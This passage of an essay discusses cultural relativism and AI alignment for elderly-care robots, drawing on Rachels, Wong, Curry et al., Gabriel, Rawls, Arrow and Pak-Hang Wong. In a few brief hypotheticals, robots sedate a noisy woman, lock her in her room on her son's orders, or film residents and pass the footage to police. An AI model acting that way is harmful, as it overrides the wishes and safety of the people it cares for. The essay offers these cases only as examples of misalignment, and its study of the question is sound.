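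On this view, a robot that treats an old woman's health as a family matter and one that treats it as her own business could both be aligned. A robot that sedated her because she was noisy would be misaligned even if her neighbours approved.

A universalist can accept most of this. Rachels proposes judging every society's practices by whether they help or hinder the welfare of the people they affect, and he agrees that many practices, including funeral rites, are only customs. So he believes in one morality with room for local variation, while David Wong believes in several moralities within shared limits. A manufacturer could follow either view and build nearly the same robots.

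Rachels and David Wong differ mainly when two adequate moralities conflict, as when a mother lives by one and her daughter by the other. Rachels could say that one of the women is mistaken. Wong would say that perhaps neither is, and he recommends accommodation, which means staying on good terms with people whose values one does not share. His position is weakest where it depends on the idea of a worthwhile life, since people who disagree about morality often disagree about what makes a life worthwhile.

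### What sixty societies approve of

If all workable moralities share some limits, the anthropological record should contain signs of them. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate*, looked for such signs in 60 societies, which they chose to represent all regions of the world. They think that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, that is, situations in which everyone involved can gain. From game theory and evolutionary biology they derived seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should regard as good:

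- helping one's family
- helping one's group
- returning favours, and also avenging injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property.

They searched an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of particular societies, and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had judged relevant, and the three discussed their disagreements. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them people approved of the cooperative behaviour.

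The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

The result is weaker than 961 out of 962 suggests. The average society had evidence on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, so more than a third of cases had no evidence either way. Coders could also count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and those phrases may be the ethnographer's own. Agreement between the coders was only moderate at first, and it was poor for fairness because the third coder had included sharing in general. But they disagreed only about whether a paragraph belonged in the count, never about whether it was positive or negative, so it would take many coding errors to hide a society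 that condemned helping one's family.

This is good evidence against the idea that moralities have nothing in common. It does not show that the seven behaviours are right, since Rachels's point applies to agreement as much as to disagreement, and everyone could be mistaken. The list gives some reason for caution, because it includes revenge, going to war for one's group and obedience to superiors, and a robot aligned with all of these would be alarming.

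Curry and colleagues also say little about which value should take priority when two conflict. They found 18 further passages in which the seven values conflicted, half of them between family and group. Values also conflict in the missed-medicine case. The daughter can appeal to caring for a frail relative, and her mother to trusting someone, respecting one's elders and respecting people's personal space. The study's coding instructions count all four as good. Even if all 60 societies approve of all four, they could still give the robot different orders.

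Rachels reaches a similar conclusion without field data. He argues that no society could last unless it cared for its young, valued truthfulness and forbade murder. The point about truthfulness carries over to robots fairly directly. If a robot lied whenever lying was convenient, nobody in any country could rely on it when it said that a patient had already taken her pill.

### Different aims, or one aim and different means

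Two societies that share a value can still want different behaviour from a robot if they hold different factual beliefs. Rachels gives the example of a people who refuse to eat cows, even when food is short, because they believe a dead person's soul may enter a cow. Beef eaters also think it is wrong to eat a dead relative, so what looks like a difference in values is a disagreement about whether a cow could be one.

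One way to tell whether two societies have different aims for a robot is to ask whether they would still want different things from it if they held the same factual beliefs and lived in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, they share an aim and differ only over the means.

The test works fairly well on the missed-medicine case. Suppose a nurse visits every morning in one town, while in another the daughter next door is the only person who can bring insulin. A robot that protects the mother from serious harm, and otherwise lets her decide who knows, will tell the nurse in the first town and the daughter in the second. The robots behave differently because the towns have different health services. Language can have the same effect. In some families "don't tell my daughter" means exactly that, and in others it means "don't worry her unless it's serious". A robot that interprets the words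 differently in the two families is still trying to do what the mother asked.

One remaining difference concerns who has authority over a patient's treatment. The philosopher Ruiping Fan argued in 1997 that East Asian medical ethics gives this authority to the family and Western medical ethics gives it to the patient, and that neither principle reduces to the other. Someone who accepts the family principle may think the daughter should know about the missed dose, whether or not her mother agrees, because such decisions belong to the family. Better information about insulin would not change that view. If Fan is right, this is a difference of aims. His argument does not show how many people in East Asia today accept the family principle, and the mother in this case evidently does not.

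The distinction breaks down when people share a list of aims but weight them differently. Take the companion robot that can calm either a child or a grandparent, but not both. Everyone involved may want to protect children, honour the old and relieve suffering. Let *c* be how much the child will suffer without help and *g* how much the grandparent will. A society gives the child's suffering a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and the grandparent's a weight of 1 − *w*. The robot should then help the child if

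*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *g*, or equivalently *c* / *g* > (1 − *w*) / *w*

Suppose that *w* is 0.6 in one country and 0.4 in another. The robot helps the child when the child's suffering is more than 0.67 times the grandparent's in the first country, and more than 1.5 times in the second. The robots therefore act differently only when the child's suffering is between 0.67 and 1.5 times the grandparent's.

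Whether these countries have different aims depends on what counts as part of an aim. If both aim to help whoever has the stronger claim, they share only the wording of that aim, because they disagree about how strong the claims are. If the weight given to each claim is part of the aim, then almost any two people have different aims, including two nurses on the same ward, and the difference is not specifically cultural. In cases like this, it is more useful to find out how widely people disagree than to argue over what to call the disagreement.

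Even where human rights lack universal agreement, cultures often differ over the rights' priority rather than their content, as Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes. National differences over robots may well be similar, and Ng and Kasneci make the same point about the Moral Machine scores.

### Choosing a target when people disagree

Gabriel thinks that developers can make progress without settling whether relativism is true. Even someone who had found the correct moral theory could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. He would rather look for principles that people could accept as fair. His starting point, that people are free and equal, is itself a moral claim that a defender of caste would reject, but it requires less agreement than a complete moral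 theory.

Human rights are one possible source of aims that cultures share. People have defended them on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian grounds, and they are already part of international law. They would clearly forbid a robot to lock the mother in her room on her son's orders. The main objection is that they cover too little. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but don't settle what a robot should do about a skipped vitamin pill. Rights to goods such as healthcare give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals. Gabriel answers this last point with the philosopher Henry Shue's idea that rights protect people against the standard threats of their time. If machines that watch and listen in the bedroom become a standard threat, people may be owed protection that nobody needed in 1948, when the Universal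 Declaration of Human Rights was adopted. Most questions about a robot's manners would still be undecided.

Developers could also look for an *overlapping consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on principles among people who support them for different reasons. A Buddhist and a Kantian might both want robots to be honest, one to avoid causing suffering and the other out of respect for reason. But people may agree only on words. Some think fairness concerns how a system reaches its decisions, while others think it concerns who ends up better off. The problem is worse with "dignity". Coeckelbergh (2025) reports the objection by Rueda and colleagues that people have invoked it both for and against care robots for the elderly. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda and colleagues add that its interpretation varies between cultures. Gabriel accepts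 that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature, and says that a real one would have to give concrete guidance and still have people's support once they had seen it in practice. Developers could work towards such a consensus by having the parties agree on cases, such as the missed dose, before they agree on a word for the principle.

If people cannot agree on principles, they may agree on a fair way of choosing them. Rawls imagined people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Someone who might turn out to be the mother, the daughter or the night nurse would have little reason to favour any of them. Gabriel expects such people to choose safe robots, probably some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must do most for the worst off. Critics of Rawls object that people who set aside their attachments are no longer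 themselves, and a Confucian could add that a daughter who forgets she is a daughter has forgotten most of what matters. A defender can reply that people behind the veil still know that human beings have mothers, but not which person they themselves will be.

Voting is more practical, but it can fail to produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups in a care home vote on whom the robots should tell about a missed dose.

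| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Nobody | The nurse | The family |
| Relatives | The family | Nobody | The nurse |
| Staff | The nurse | The family | Nobody |

Residents and relatives prefer telling nobody to telling the nurse. Residents and staff prefer telling the nurse to telling the family. Relatives and staff prefer telling the family to telling nobody. Each option therefore loses to another by two groups to one, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings avoids all problems of this kind. Gabriel, following Amartya Sen, replies that a procedure need not be perfect and that public discussion can show which proposals hold up best. Voting also gives a decision legitimacy that a company's decision lacks. But it can't protect residents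 whom everyone else outvotes, so it needs limits that a vote cannot remove.

Another proposal is to set a minimum standard for everyone and leave the rest to local choice. It draws on the American philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguishes a "thin" morality that nearly all societies recognise from the "thick" moralities of particular places. In *Cultures and Global Justice*, Hongladarom bases a model of justice on this distinction because he finds Kantian principles too formal and remote to guide poorer countries when new technology arrives. Coeckelbergh is sympathetic to a similar approach, in which societies work out a shared baseline through dialogue but interpret it differently.

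The main objection to this proposal is that it is hard to agree on a minimum that covers enough. Walzer's core, which forbids slavery, genocide and arbitrary killing, covers too little to matter for a care robot, but if we add privacy and consent, people will disagree about the minimum as well. The minimum for a robot can consist of specific prohibitions instead of broad values, which makes agreement easier. The EU and Japan, for example, have different legal traditions, yet both protect older people from sellers who exploit their fears. Gabriel also argues that AI may be hard to divide up by country. Governments have tried to localise the internet, but its basic design still shapes how people use it everywhere. A few companies' language models could likewise shape how robots behave everywhere if most of the world's robots ran on them.

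The remaining proposal is to let each user decide. This suits the mother, who has told the robot what she wants. But people's wishes can reflect what they have learned to put up with. Sen observes that someone who has had a hard life may ask for very little. Similarly, a woman who has always given way to her family may tell the robot to obey her son. One person's wishes can also harm others, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to choose. Individual choice therefore needs the same minimum, and someone to decide for those who can't.

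A different objection is that individual choice is not neutral between cultures, because it assumes that the decision belongs to the individual. Defenders of individual choice can answer that a woman who believes in family decisions may hand hers over to the family, and the robot should respect that. This answer works until she disagrees with her family. The robot then has to take a side, and if it obeys her, it rejects the principle that the family decides. One reason to prefer that result is that she can easily correct a mistaken default in favour of the individual by telling the robot to share everything, whereas changing a default that favours the family may require her to ask the people she wants to keep out.

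### Culture as an excuse

Governments have often made arguments from culture. Li (2004), in *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights*, quotes a 1991 White Paper in which the Chinese government argued that countries understand and practise human rights differently because their history, traditions and economic development differ. At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, China, Singapore, Malaysia and Iran asked for human rights practice to accommodate such differences. According to Nickel (2020), in *Human Rights*, the proponents of "Asian values" wanted less foreign criticism and less emphasis on certain rights, especially fundamental freedoms and democratic participation, but did not want to abolish all human rights. Western delegates mostly regarded this position as an excuse for repression. The conference's final declaration called on states to consider national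 and regional differences but to protect all human rights whatever their cultural system.

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong applies this dispute to AI in *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020). He describes two ways someone with bad intentions could use culture to evade an ethical demand. The first is to claim that the local culture lacks the value in question. For example, a manufacturer might say that people in a country do not care about privacy, so its robots can film them in bed without permission. The second is to claim that the culture has a conflicting value. For example, a government might say that its citizens welcome state intervention, so the robots should send the films to the police.

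Pak-Hang Wong mainly criticizes people who offer human rights as a universal framework for AI governance and leave culture out, although human rights theorists have long discussed it. Unless they explain when culture matters, they cannot say what is wrong with the manufacturer's excuse, and they may find the framework hard to apply outside the West. He returns to these limits in *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025).

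The opposite worry is that "universal" standards are really Western, as Jecker and Nakazawa argue about guidance on AI ethics. Coeckelbergh notes that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and that cultures which emphasise the community may give less importance to individual rights. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* warns that global AI rules written without the participation of poorer regions could repeat the colonial practice of imposing one people's culture on another.

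The worry that universal human rights reflect Western values has some historical support. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. But people from outside the West also shaped the declaration. Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among its main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India is usually credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in its first article.

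Where a standard came from does not determine whether it is good. A stronger objection is that people who had no part in writing the standards might have noticed something missing, such as duties to the community or the land. That is a reason to invite them and add to the list, but it does not justify withholding existing protections from a woman in a care home because the idea of privacy reached her country from abroad.

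Protecting human rights can also mean protecting culture. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) treats cultural rights as part of the human rights framework, and international law includes a right to take part in cultural life. People can therefore claim a robot that speaks their language and respects their prayers as a matter of human rights. Cao adds that cultural exceptions to human rights particularly harm women, because people often invoke tradition to defend practices that deny women freedom and equality. This could easily happen with care robots, because women do so much of the unpaid care. Some Japanese roboticists have already dismissed a question about women's employment as Western.

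Governments can also use human rights as an excuse. Coeckelbergh observes that the United States and the EU invoke them in their competition with China, while China invokes social stability.

To judge whether a claim about values is fair or an excuse, it is more informative to find out whom it disadvantages and whether they could safely object than to note whether it uses the word "culture" or "universal". Suppose a company says that the residents of its care homes come from a culture that does not value privacy. It could test this by giving each resident a switch that turns off the robot's camera, making sure that staff cannot see who has used it, and counting how many residents leave the camera on.
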